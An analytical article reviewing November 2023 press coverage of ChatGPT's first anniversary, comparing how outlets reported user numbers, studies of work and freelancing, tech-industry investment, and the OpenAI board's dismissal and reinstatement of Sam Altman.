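# Press retrospectives on ChatGPT's first anniversary, November 2023

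## The anniversary coverage and the year it looked back on

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released it to the public on 30 November 2022. In late November and early December 2023, news agencies, broadcasters, websites and magazines marked its first anniversary by looking back on the year. Writers credited ChatGPT with effects on work and study, on competition between technology companies, and on the way governments deal with AI. The coverage came out just after a crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned within days.

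### What OpenAI released in November 2022

ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Its answers come from a large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes by making that prediction repeatedly.

OpenAI said in its launch post that it had made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a narrower purpose. People the company called AI trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI then took messages the chatbot had written, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them by quality. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and used the scores to adjust the chatbot toward the kind of answer the trainers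 preferred. It repeated this process several times.

The technology behind ChatGPT was some years old. In The Conversation's *ChatGPT turns 1* (2023), Tim Gorichanaz, who researches technology and human information behaviour, noted that the first GPT model dated from 2018 and credited the chat window with setting off the boom. Luke Larsen pointed out in Digital Trends' *One year ago, ChatGPT started a revolution* that ChatGPT was neither the first public chatbot nor the first large language model. OpenAI added a free web page where anyone could type a question.

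OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT. It labelled the release a "research preview", and Altman's announcement described "an early demo" with a lot of limitations (reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). In *One Year In, ChatGPT's Legacy Is Clear*, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic recalled that OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

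The writers who marked the anniversary were judging a rather different product from the one OpenAI had launched. The launch version handled only text, and its training data stopped at September 2021. According to Axios' *The technology behind ChatGPT is evolving insanely fast* (2023), it was also highly prone to making up facts, which introduced the public to a new meaning of "hallucination", a false statement that a language model presents as fact. By November 2023 OpenAI had extended the training data to April 2023 and connected the chatbot to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and users could submit photos and documents or speak to it.

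The retrospectives measured ChatGPT's audience in active users or in visits. Active users are the different people who use a service within a stated period, such as a week or a month. Visits count each time someone opens the site, so one person can make many. OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly active users in November 2023, and Digiday (2023) reported 1.7 billion visits for October, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb.

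The retrospectives did not always distinguish ChatGPT from other AI products. ChatGPT is the chatbot, GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 are models behind it, and Bing Chat was a separate Microsoft product that used OpenAI's technology. In NPR's *Looking back at the transformative first year of ChatGPT*, Kelly and Allyn (2023) discussed the time ChatGPT professed love to a New York Times reporter. Bing's chatbot produced those messages, as the writer Vauhini Vara correctly recalled in *One Year In and ChatGPT Already Has Us Doing Its Bidding*. In The Conversation's *A year of ChatGPT*, the AI professor Toby Walsh included cloned voices and a faked audio clip from the 2023 Slovak election in his account of how "this technology" had changed the world. An effect that a writer credited to ChatGPT may therefore be an effect of generative AI in general.

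### The year in dates

The February and March 2023 dates below come from a chronology in Axios' *Six months in, ChatGPT still mesmerizes and dismays* (2023). Business Insider's *ChatGPT just turned one* (2023) gives the date of OpenAI's developer conference, and CMSWire's *ChatGPT turns 1* gives the date of Altman's dismissal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
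| February 2023 | Microsoft unveils Bing Chat; OpenAI starts a paid version of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model; Google opens its own chatbot, Bard; Elon Musk and other technology figures sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training new models |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a short statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" |
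| October 2023 | US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| Early November 2023 | The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI holds its developer conference, DevDay, and introduces custom versions of ChatGPT |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman celebrates an agreed return |
| 29 November 2023 | OpenAI confirms Altman as chief executive |

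The March letter and the May statement both concerned existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that it benefits all of humanity.

Altman's return has two dates because the company announced it twice. The Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), published on 23 November, already treated him as back in the job. CNN's Catherine Thorbecke (2023), in *A year after ChatGPT's release, the AI revolution is just beginning*, reported both the previous week's deal and the blog post that made it official on Wednesday 29 November, the day before the anniversary.

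### Who wrote what

Several of the anniversary pieces came from organisations that supply text to other outlets, including CNN, Bloomberg and the French agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Bloomberg, a financial news service, published *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything*, and Malaysia's The Star ran AFP's report as *Big Tech in charge as ChatGPT turns one*. Axios, an American news site that publishes in short bullet points, put out two pieces on 28 November. One was the account of the technology already mentioned, and the other, *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023), covered the large technology companies one by one.

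On the day itself, Capelouto (2023) compiled *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, a digest of other outlets' views, for the news site Semafor. David Pierce wrote an essay for the technology site The Verge, and the newsletter AIPressRoom copied it as *ChatGPT turns one*. Höppner (2023) interviewed a programmer, students and a university official for *ChatGPT one year on*, published by DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

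The date given for Vara's essay in The New York Times is 19 December, nearly three weeks after the anniversary. That date comes from *The Year A.I. Became the User and We Became the Tool* (usonian, 2023), a post on the forum Democratic Underground that copies the essay's opening under that headline. The table's dates for Bloomberg and AFP are those of reprints, so the originals may be slightly older.

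| Outlet | Author | Date (2023) | Kind of piece | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, on companies | No byline | 28 November | News analysis | Every technology giant began to reorganise around generative AI, with Apple furthest behind |
| Axios, on the technology | No byline | 28 November | News analysis | The technology improved so fast that the original looks "almost quaint" |
| AFP | No byline | 29 November | News analysis | The board crisis left no doubt that Big Tech is in charge |
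| Bloomberg | No byline | 30 November | News feature | ChatGPT brought AI into public consciousness, and anxiety with it |
| CNN | Catherine Thorbecke | 30 November | News feature | Hope, hype and fear across the economy, with the larger effects still to come |
| NPR | Mary Louise Kelly and Bobby Allyn | 30 November | Radio conversation | Transformative, and also controversial |
| Semafor | J.D. Capelouto | 30 November | Digest | ChatGPT made AI mainstream |
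| The Verge | David Pierce | 30 November | Essay | It changed the whole technology industry, although most of the technology is still poor |
| Digital Trends | Luke Larsen | 30 November | Column | A big deal, but for most people life goes on as before |
| DW | Stephanie Höppner | 30 November | News feature | Far-reaching effects on work and study, with answers that need checking |
| The Atlantic | Charlie Warzel | 30 November | Essay | ChatGPT matters more as a cultural object than as a tool |
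| The Conversation | Toby Walsh | 30 November | Academic's essay | Five changes: AI safety, jobs, the student essay, copyright, misinformation |
| The Conversation | Tim Gorichanaz | Late November | Academic's essay | A good interface made the success, and hype made the anxiety |
| The New York Times | Vauhini Vara | 19 December | Opinion essay | People learned to blame themselves for the machine's faults while its makers gained power |

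The news reports lean heavily on a few quoted experts. Allyn's suggestion that people may one day rank ChatGPT with the iPhone or the internet came from one computer scientist, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania. Thorbecke quoted Jeff Clune at length on how the world "woke up to the AI revolution". Clune is a professor and, as Thorbecke disclosed, a former research manager at OpenAI. She contrasted his view with that of Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who thought it was too soon to know whether ChatGPT had lived up to the hype.

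The essayists drew more on their own experience, which made them less enthusiastic. Warzel found ChatGPT too untrustworthy for research and of little help with his writing. Larsen reported that it played a smaller part in his trade than readers might think. Both are professional writers with high standards for prose, so their disappointment is weak evidence of how useful programmers or office workers found it. Warzel acknowledged this when he described people who keep a ChatGPT window open all day.

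### Reprints and borrowed quotations

Several of the anniversary articles were republished copies, so counting articles overstates the number of separate judgments. Bloomberg's text appeared in South Africa's Daily Maverick, in the American trade magazine Financial Advisor as *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything*, and in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post under a new headline, *ChatGPT one year on*. The local American broadcasters KRDO, KTVZ, ABC 17 and KION all posted Thorbecke's story, and NPR's member stations posted the conversation between Kelly and Allyn. Agencies and networks normally share work this way, but someone who searched for the anniversary and found ten pages could easily have been reading only three or four different texts.

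Reprinting also made the coverage look more international than it was. National Herald's *ChatGPT one year on* (2023) and LatestLY's *ChatGPT one year on* (2023) are Indian reprints of Höppner's article, and *ChatGPT, one year on* is an Indian newsletter's reprint of the essay by Gorichanaz (2023). Ten of the fourteen pieces in the table come from American outlets. All fourteen are in English, though Höppner's was translated from German. Even Euronews' *ChatGPT a year on* (2023), a European piece outside the table, measured the chatbot's importance partly by its challenge to Google.

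The coverage is mostly about the United States, with some attention to Europe and Australia, so it can't support broad claims about how "the world" received ChatGPT. For example, Bloomberg's reporters listed Bard, Claude, Pi, Grok and Amazon's Q as chatbots people could now choose from, all from American companies. They left out Ernie Bot, which the Chinese company Baidu had launched in March 2023.

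Writers also borrowed from each other. Capelouto's digest for Semafor took the phrase "user experience breakthrough" from a researcher the technology site TechCrunch had interviewed, the "almost quaint" line from Axios, and a prediction of an even faster second year from Pierce's essay of the same day. The digest is a useful guide to what journalists were saying, but it adds little evidence of its own, and counting it alongside the pieces it quotes would count their opinions twice.

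The story of the staff bets spread in a similar way. Warzel and his colleague Karen Hao had reported it earlier in November, Willison (2023) quoted a passage with the same details on his blog on 20 November, and Warzel told it again on the anniversary. The phrase "low-key research preview" from the passage Willison quoted also appears in Business Insider's piece. Some statistics also came from a single source. Gorichanaz, Pierce and Bloomberg's reporters all took the figure of 100 million weekly users from OpenAI.

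A few outlets let the chatbot contribute. On NPR, Leila Fadel (2023) introduced a birthday story, complete with digital candles, that ChatGPT had generated and a speech program read aloud. Vara closed her essay with a passage about herself that she had asked ChatGPT to write. She used it as a pointed joke, since the generated text had her comparing AI to a symphony after she had spent the whole essay complaining.

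### A retrospective from before the board crisis

Some retrospectives appeared before the anniversary. Azeem Azhar, an investor and analyst, wrote one for GZERO Media, a publication on world politics, in the week of the Bletchley summit, about two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. His column therefore helps to separate the effects of ChatGPT's first year from the shock of its last two weeks.

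Azhar had already covered much of what later articles would. He described large technology companies reversing course to pursue generative AI, a Hollywood strike over the terms on which studios would introduce it, lawsuits by artists and writers, and governments that ChatGPT "woke" from slow deliberation. He gave history more space than most of the anniversary writers did, drawing a comparison with the Industrial Revolution in England, where owners took the early gains from machines and wages caught up only later, probably through the labour movement. He saw the dispute over AI at work as one about how to split the gains.

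The accounts differ most clearly in how they treat OpenAI. Azhar's column presents Altman as the man who posted an innocuous tweet, and Microsoft's months-old deal with OpenAI as good preparation by a company that had "its ducks in a row". Four weeks later, AFP's reporter presented the same deal as a source of conflict inside OpenAI, and took the outcome of the crisis as proof that commercial interests had won.

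Nine of the fourteen pieces in the table mention the board crisis, but they give it very different weight. AFP's verdict depends on it, and Vara used it to argue that the people behind the technology hold the real power. Höppner gave it one sentence near the end. Walsh and Gorichanaz left it out, and their conclusions about jobs, misinformation and regulation would have been much the same in October, before the crisis. The crisis changed coverage of who controls OpenAI far more than coverage of ChatGPT's effects on everyone else.

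## How many people used ChatGPT, and what it did to work

Almost every anniversary piece gives a number for ChatGPT's audience. The numbers differ because OpenAI counted its users, outside analysts estimated traffic, and a polling organisation asked Americans whether they had tried the chatbot. There is less evidence on how ChatGPT affected work, and most of it comes from two studies, which several writers simplified.

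### Counting the audience

The earliest figure is one million users in five days. Altman announced it in December 2022, and Fortune (2023) and many others repeated it. The figure is a running total, so it includes people who asked one question and never came back.

The figure of 100 million monthly users came from analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, rather than from OpenAI. They published it in a research note on 1 February 2023 as an estimate for January. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), they used data from Similarweb, which showed about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double the December level. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* adds that the note gave 57 million monthly users for ChatGPT's first month.

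Neither outlet explained how the analysts converted daily visitors into monthly users, a calculation that depends on how often the average person visited. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days adds up to about 400 million, counting each person once for every day they visited, so 100 million users implies that the average user came on four days. If the average were two days, the same traffic would mean 200 million users. Thorbecke kept the word "estimated" when she used the figure, but Walsh omitted it in The Conversation.

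The 100 million weekly users that Altman announced at DevDay came from OpenAI's own records, which outsiders could not check. The number matches the January figure by coincidence, but usage had grown, because the January figure counted monthly users. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month is in the monthly count but missing from most weekly counts, so 100 million weekly users means a larger number over a month. TechCrunch's *One year later, ChatGPT is still alive and kicking* (2023) gave 140.7 million unique visitors for October. ChatGPT had 1.7 billion visits that month, or about twelve per visitor.

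The table below lists visit figures from Digiday, Höppner, TechInformed (2023) and Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits, 4B Page Views* (2023). The January figure covers OpenAI's whole website.

| Period | Visits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 153,000 | Digiday |
| December 2022 | 266 million | Digiday |
| January 2023 | 667 million | Synthedia |
| May 2023 | 1.8 billion | TechInformed |
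| August 2023 | 1.43 billion | Höppner |
| October 2023 | 1.7 billion | Digiday |
| November 2023 | 1.67 billion (preliminary) | Digiday |

Höppner pointed out that visits to the website leave out anyone who reached OpenAI's models through another company's app. Walsh wrote that ChatGPT was "available to more than a billion people" through Microsoft's Bing search, Skype and Snapchat, but that figure includes everyone who had one of those products, whether or not they used its chatbot.

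Only the survey shows what share of a population had tried ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that 58% of US adults had heard of it and 14% had used it. Pew published this in May but surveyed the 10,701 respondents in mid-March. By the anniversary, Pew had a newer figure from July, when 18% had used it, according to Tech Newsday's *Only 18% of Americans have used ChatGPT*. These percentages aren't comparable to OpenAI's weekly count, because they cover one country, leave out teenagers and include people who had tried the chatbot only once.

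### A thousandfold error

TechInformed reported that "152.7 million people" visited ChatGPT's address in November 2022 and that the number had almost doubled by December. But ChatGPT was public for only one day that November, and Digiday reported 153,000 visits for release day, which is 152,700 rounded. TechInformed almost certainly misread thousands as millions. This would also explain the remark about doubling, since December's 266 million is a little under twice 152.7 million but about 1,700 times 152,700.

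Other figures also make the larger number impossible to believe. ChatGPT took five days to reach its first million users. Synthedia reports that OpenAI's website had 183 million page views in all of November, which would be barely more than one for each of TechInformed's visitors.

TechInformed also treated visits as people, writing that "visitors" peaked at 1.8 billion in May, although the next paragraph of its article gives OpenAI's figure of 100 million users a week. The newsletter The Peak made the same mistake when it reported "1.8 billion monthly users", which would have been more than a fifth of the world's population.

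### Why so many people tried it

Gorichanaz attributed the boom to the chat window. He argued that people infer intelligence from conversation, so a program that converses is both easy to use and impressive. He noted that OpenAI's earlier products, such as the image generator DALL-E, had not attracted the same immediate attention, and he compared ChatGPT with the Macintosh, web browsers and the iPhone. Stella Biderman, an AI researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, took a similar view in her interview with TechCrunch, which is the source of the phrase "user experience breakthrough".

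The chat window is a plausible but incomplete explanation for ChatGPT's popularity, since it had not made earlier chatbots popular. Larsen, in Digital Trends, credited the precision and naturalness of ChatGPT's language, which depend on the model. OpenAI had also trained that model for conversation. The public got the chat window and the better answers on the same day, so user numbers cannot separate their effects.

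Google's Bard offered a similar chat window from March 2023. In November it drew 267 million visits, about a sixth of ChatGPT's total, so being first and well known must have helped ChatGPT. Walsh's explanation was that "the plumbing was already in place". Most people took about a decade to start using the web, he wrote, but they were already online when ChatGPT arrived.

### Doubts about how much had changed

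Larsen was unusual among the anniversary writers in using Pew's survey, and he concluded that "mostly, life continues as it did before". That was a fair description of most people's lives, since 14% or 18% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. His claim that the user base had shrunk over the months was less well supported. Visits fell 10% in June, but they were rising again by October, and OpenAI's later counts show no lasting decline. Willison (2024) noted that the company announced in August 2024 that it had more than 200 million weekly users, twice the figure of the previous November.

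ChatGPT's user count has risen much further since its first anniversary. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ChatGPT now has more paying users than it had weekly users in November 2023. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites a similarly large estimate, 1 billion monthly users, from the market research firm Sensor Tower. In a Pew survey from early 2025, only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT.

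Another sceptic, Campbell (2023), doubted whether ChatGPT had a purpose. In *One Year Later, We're Still Figuring Out What To Do With ChatGPT*, an opinion piece for the technology site Inverse, he considered it as a search engine, a "second brain" for managing documents and a creative tool. He did not think it good enough at any of these to justify rebuilding existing products around it. He noted that Bing reportedly held only 6.47% of the American search market in July 2023, months after Microsoft had added a chatbot.

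In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study carried out with OpenAI, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

### Schools and universities

Students and teachers felt the effects early. Walsh recalled immediate bans by schools and education authorities, and Bloomberg's reporters wrote that schools "banned and unbanned the service". Walsh's argument was milder than his section heading, "Death of the essay". He wrote that teachers set essays to develop research, communication and critical thinking skills, which people will still need. He also expected chatbots to become good tutors.

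Campbell called the crisis in American schools "overblown" because AI-written essays sounded good but made no argumentative sense. Martin Wan, of the association of German university rectors, told Höppner he doubted that ChatGPT could support plagiarism on a large scale, because its references rarely looked like a scientific bibliography. Both arguments relied on faults in the 2023 product, so they offered schools little long-term reassurance. OpenAI had already begun to connect the chatbot to the web and was promising to reduce its false statements.

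Wan described a consensus in German universities against banning such tools, but the universities had no common rules. Among the students Höppner spoke to, Dom said he would not have passed his last exam without ChatGPT, while Mariya did not trust it. None of these pieces measured how much students cheated or whether they learned less, so the coverage is better evidence of how schools reacted than of how ChatGPT affected education.

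### The consulting experiment

Estimates of ChatGPT use at work depended on the survey question. In Pew's March survey, about one in ten employed adults who had heard of ChatGPT had used it for their job. TechInformed cited a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which a third of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one business function, so an organisation counted even if only one department used it.

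Thorbecke and Azhar both cited an experiment at Boston Consulting Group on AI's effect on performance. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) had 758 of the firm's consultants do a task without AI to establish a baseline, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

About half the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing and launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than the control group and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% better.

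The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, as published in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus training. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it doesn't, even though they look equally hard to people.

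Thorbecke reported an improvement of "some 40%", and Azhar reported 43%. Thorbecke's figure compares all the consultants who had AI with those who did not. Azhar's covers only the weaker half and compares their scores with their own baseline. Azhar's figure probably overstates the tool's effect, since some people who do badly on one task will do better on the next by chance. The stronger half improved by 17% on the same measure.

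About two thirds of the participants had AI, though Azhar also wrote that only half did. They used GPT-4, the most capable model then available, which people using ChatGPT for free did not have, but he called it "garden-variety AI". More importantly, neither writer mentioned the brand task, on which AI made highly trained people perform worse. A reader of either piece would have thought that the tool simply improved consultants' work.

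The headline figure is also lower in the published version, where quality rose by an average of 32%, from 4.4 out of 10 to between 5.7 and 5.9. That is still a large effect, but it was measured in an exercise lasting a few hours and does not show how much more a consulting firm would produce over a year.

### Freelancers and the job market

Experiments of this kind measure what people can do with AI, but provide little evidence about whether anyone will still hire them. To learn about hiring, the anniversary writers relied on a study of Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 92,500 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They measured how jobs and earnings changed for writers, proofreaders and copy-editors after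 ChatGPT's release, then subtracted the change for freelancers in less affected occupations to remove changes that affected the whole site.

By this measure, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. Walsh wrote that an unnamed study of an online job marketplace had found that earnings for writing and editing fell by more than 10%. If he meant this study, his figure is about double the study's main estimate. He may have used another of its results, a drop of roughly 10% in the chance of getting any job in a given month.

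Thorbecke made two mistakes in reporting a study by Hui and colleagues. She wrote that ChatGPT's release had hurt copywriters and graphic designers, but the study's result for designers is about DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, image generators that came out months before ChatGPT. She also reported that the most skilled freelancers seemed to suffer most, but Hui and colleagues called their evidence for this "suggestive", and for writers many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

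Upwork was a sensible place to look for early effects because clients there can stop hiring from one week to the next. It is also an unusual part of the labour market. The average freelancer in the data earned $171 a month on the site, and the researchers had no data on what freelancers earned elsewhere.

Wider evidence was scarce in 2023. Bloomberg cited the jobs site Indeed, which had found twenty times as many job advertisements mentioning AI as before ChatGPT, though these were still only six in every 10,000. Höppner quoted an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate up to 300 million jobs, but the bank expected AI to complement most jobs and replace few. TechRadar's *Happy birthday ChatGPT* said that few journalists had lost their jobs as a direct result of AI, but accepted that some in the media had lost work.

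Later evidence suggests a narrower effect than many people feared in 2023. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits poorly with Thorbecke's account, in which the most skilled had the most to lose, and with the hopeful reading of the consulting experiment. Because GPT-4 helped the weaker consultants most, one might have expected employers to want more beginners equipped with it. Employers may instead have given the same work to fewer, more experienced people, although the employment gap could have other causes.

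## Competition between technology companies and control of OpenAI

The anniversary writers were more certain about ChatGPT's effect on the technology industry than about its effect on jobs. Most of them wrote that ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google, that Microsoft used its partnership with OpenAI to put chatbots into its software, that the other large companies changed their plans to keep up, and that all these companies needed chips from Nvidia. The writers disagreed about why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, and only some of them drew conclusions from the crisis about who controls AI.

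### How the large companies responded

Axios reviewed the five dominant companies in turn and reported that most of Silicon Valley saw generative AI as the biggest opportunity for a new platform since the iPhone in 2007. It contrasted this with the previous five years, when hearings, bills and lawsuits had failed to slow any of the five. A year after ChatGPT's release, however, the same companies were still on top, and Apple, which had done the least with generative AI, was the most valuable.

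Axios wrote that Google's internal work on generative AI had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT came out, but that the company had been wary of releasing it because of possible harms. After ChatGPT's release, there were reports of a "code red" inside Google. The company began putting AI-written summaries at the top of search results, although its leaders worried about the effect on advertising. It also turned DeepMind, the research lab it had bought in 2014, toward making products. If Axios was right, ChatGPT mainly made Google more willing to release what it could already build. But Axios gave no source for the comparison, and outsiders could not test Google's unreleased models. Pierce, in The Verge, claimed only that Google had invented much of the underlying technology.

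Over the year, Microsoft added assistants called copilots to its office software, its operating system and its cloud service. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was now "the copilot company". Bloomberg concluded that the partnership with OpenAI had sent Microsoft "vaulting ahead of rivals".

Meta talked less about the metaverse, the virtual world it had renamed itself after in 2021, and more about AI. It released its models openly for others to build on. According to Axios, this was a defensive move to keep a rival from controlling AI the way Apple and Google controlled smartphones through their operating systems.

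Amazon relied on its cloud business and had made little impression with a chatbot of its own. Axios did not mention Amazon's largest AI investment, up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Axios called Apple, whose main launch of the year was a headset, the "most conspicuous laggard". It added that Apple has often waited for a technology to mature before entering a market, so the delay might have been deliberate.

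Nvidia designs the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that developers use to train AI models, and it sold them to rival companies. Pierce wrote that AI had made Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world. AFP reported that the chips were expensive and hard to get, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were first in line for them. A startup that wanted to challenge those three companies would therefore often have to rent computing power from one of them.

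### Why the investment figures differ

Bloomberg reported that investors had put more than $21 billion into generative AI startups in the first nine months of 2023. Pierce gave $17.9 billion for the third quarter alone. Both took their figures from PitchBook, which collects data on private investment. The two figures cannot measure the same thing, because that would leave only about $3.5 billion for the first half of the year, and Microsoft had agreed in January to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

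AI startups of all kinds raised $17.9 billion in the third quarter of 2023, according to *AI hype sends funding for the sector's startups soaring to $17.9 billion* (McBride, 2023), a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried in October. PitchBook defines AI broadly, and the deals in its *Q3 2023 Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Report Preview* (2023) include the brain-implant company Neuralink, a drug developer and a maker of industrial robots. Generative AI startups raised $6.1 billion that quarter, according to Silicon Republic's *Data reveals dip in generative AI funding* (2023). That total counts the full $4 billion of Amazon's investment of "up to" $4 billion in Anthropic. The number of generative AI deals fell by nearly a third, to 101.

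Pierce used the larger figure to support his remark that seemingly any company with "AI" in its pitch could raise money. Two weeks earlier, PitchBook's own analyst, Burke (2023), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Generative AI VC Trends*. Burke counted $23.2 billion for generative AI startups up to 15 October, but $15.3 billion came from Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection AI and Amazon's deal with Anthropic. The remaining $7.9 billion was ordinary venture capital, which was only on course to match its 2021 total. Of the 33 product categories Burke tracked, 18 had reached their 2022 number of deals.

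It made sense for Burke to separate out the three partnerships, because part of the investment in such deals comes back to the investor as sales. A cloud company commits money or computing power to a startup, which promises to use that company's cloud. Burke called these "round-trip" deals. Corporate investors took part in 26.7% of generative AI deals in 2023, but those deals made up 89.7% of the money invested.

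| Amount | What PitchBook counted | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17.9 billion | All AI companies | July to September 2023 | McBride |
| $6.1 billion | Generative AI startups | July to September 2023 | Silicon Republic |
| More than $21 billion | Generative AI startups | January to September 2023 | Bloomberg |
| $23.2 billion | Generative AI startups | 1 January to 15 October 2023 | Burke |
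| $7.9 billion | The same, without the three partnerships | 1 January to 15 October 2023 | Burke |

Bloomberg's comparison with 2022 is somewhat uncertain because the figures for that year differ. WRAL TechWire (2023) gives exact figures of $21.4 billion for the nine months and $5.1 billion for all of 2022, but the growth rate in Burke's report implies about $6.6 billion for 2022. The difference may be because PitchBook had more than doubled its list of generative AI companies during the year. Investment had more than tripled on either figure.

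Bloomberg also reported that much of the money had come from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which Pierce's figure could not show. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023) later put their share at about two thirds of the $27 billion that PitchBook estimated for the full year.

These figures also qualify Thorbecke's description of ChatGPT as a "lifeline for Silicon Valley" after the layoffs of 2022. Total startup funding fell 31% in the third quarter, to $73 billion, even as AI funding rose 27%. McBride reported that most other categories shrank, and that total AI funding was still lower than two years before. The boom helped a few AI companies and their suppliers, while most startups were still in a slump.

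It has grown far larger since. Struta (2025), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, counted $73.6 billion for generative AI companies in the first nine months of 2025. S&P defines the category in its own way, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Bloomberg's $21 billion, but the anniversary writers were clearly describing an early stage of the boom.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI had an unusual structure for a company at the centre of this race. A nonprofit's board controlled the business, and the directors owed their loyalty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. When they dismissed Altman, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

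The anniversary coverage gave different explanations for Altman's firing. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Altman and the board had disagreed about how fast to develop AI and make money from it, and reported that the board had fired him "in part" for this reason. On NPR, Kelly and Allyn omitted that qualification, and Allyn said that people close to the company attributed the firing to Altman perhaps releasing products too quickly. AFP went furthest, describing a rebellion by people who wanted to keep "the money-makers" at bay, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

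Thorbecke was more careful. She called the stated reasons vague and reported that sources had told her CNN colleague Kara Swisher of tension between Altman's wish to move aggressively and the board's caution. Pierce wrote that the reasons were still unknown and offered several possibilities, including a power struggle and a disagreement over safety. Semafor also called the reasons unclear.

The dispute over speed was a plausible explanation because some OpenAI staff were already known to worry about safety while others wanted to sell products, and Altman had just announced new products at DevDay. But no director had publicly given that explanation, and the reports relied on anonymous sources during a fight for control of the company, when both sides had reasons to talk to journalists.

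### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship and a loss of trust. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported that, according to the firm, the decision did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

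That contradicts the explanation on NPR, but the review is limited as evidence. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, according to OpenAI (2023). They had an interest in showing that the matter was closed. But Taylor said publicly that the old board had acted in good faith, a somewhat inconvenient finding for Altman.

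Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, gave her account in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors learned about on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

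The ChatGPT example is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, because OpenAI's staff had expected little of the release, and a chief executive might not think to tell the board about a minor research preview. The example does show how little the directors knew about the company they were supposed to oversee. The false information about safety processes would be far more serious, since the board could not judge whether OpenAI was moving too fast without knowing what precautions the company took.

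Toner was defending her own decision, but others shared her complaint. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and other material for the board, alleging that Altman had a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety. But within days of the dismissal in November 2023, Sutskever apologised for his part in it and signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

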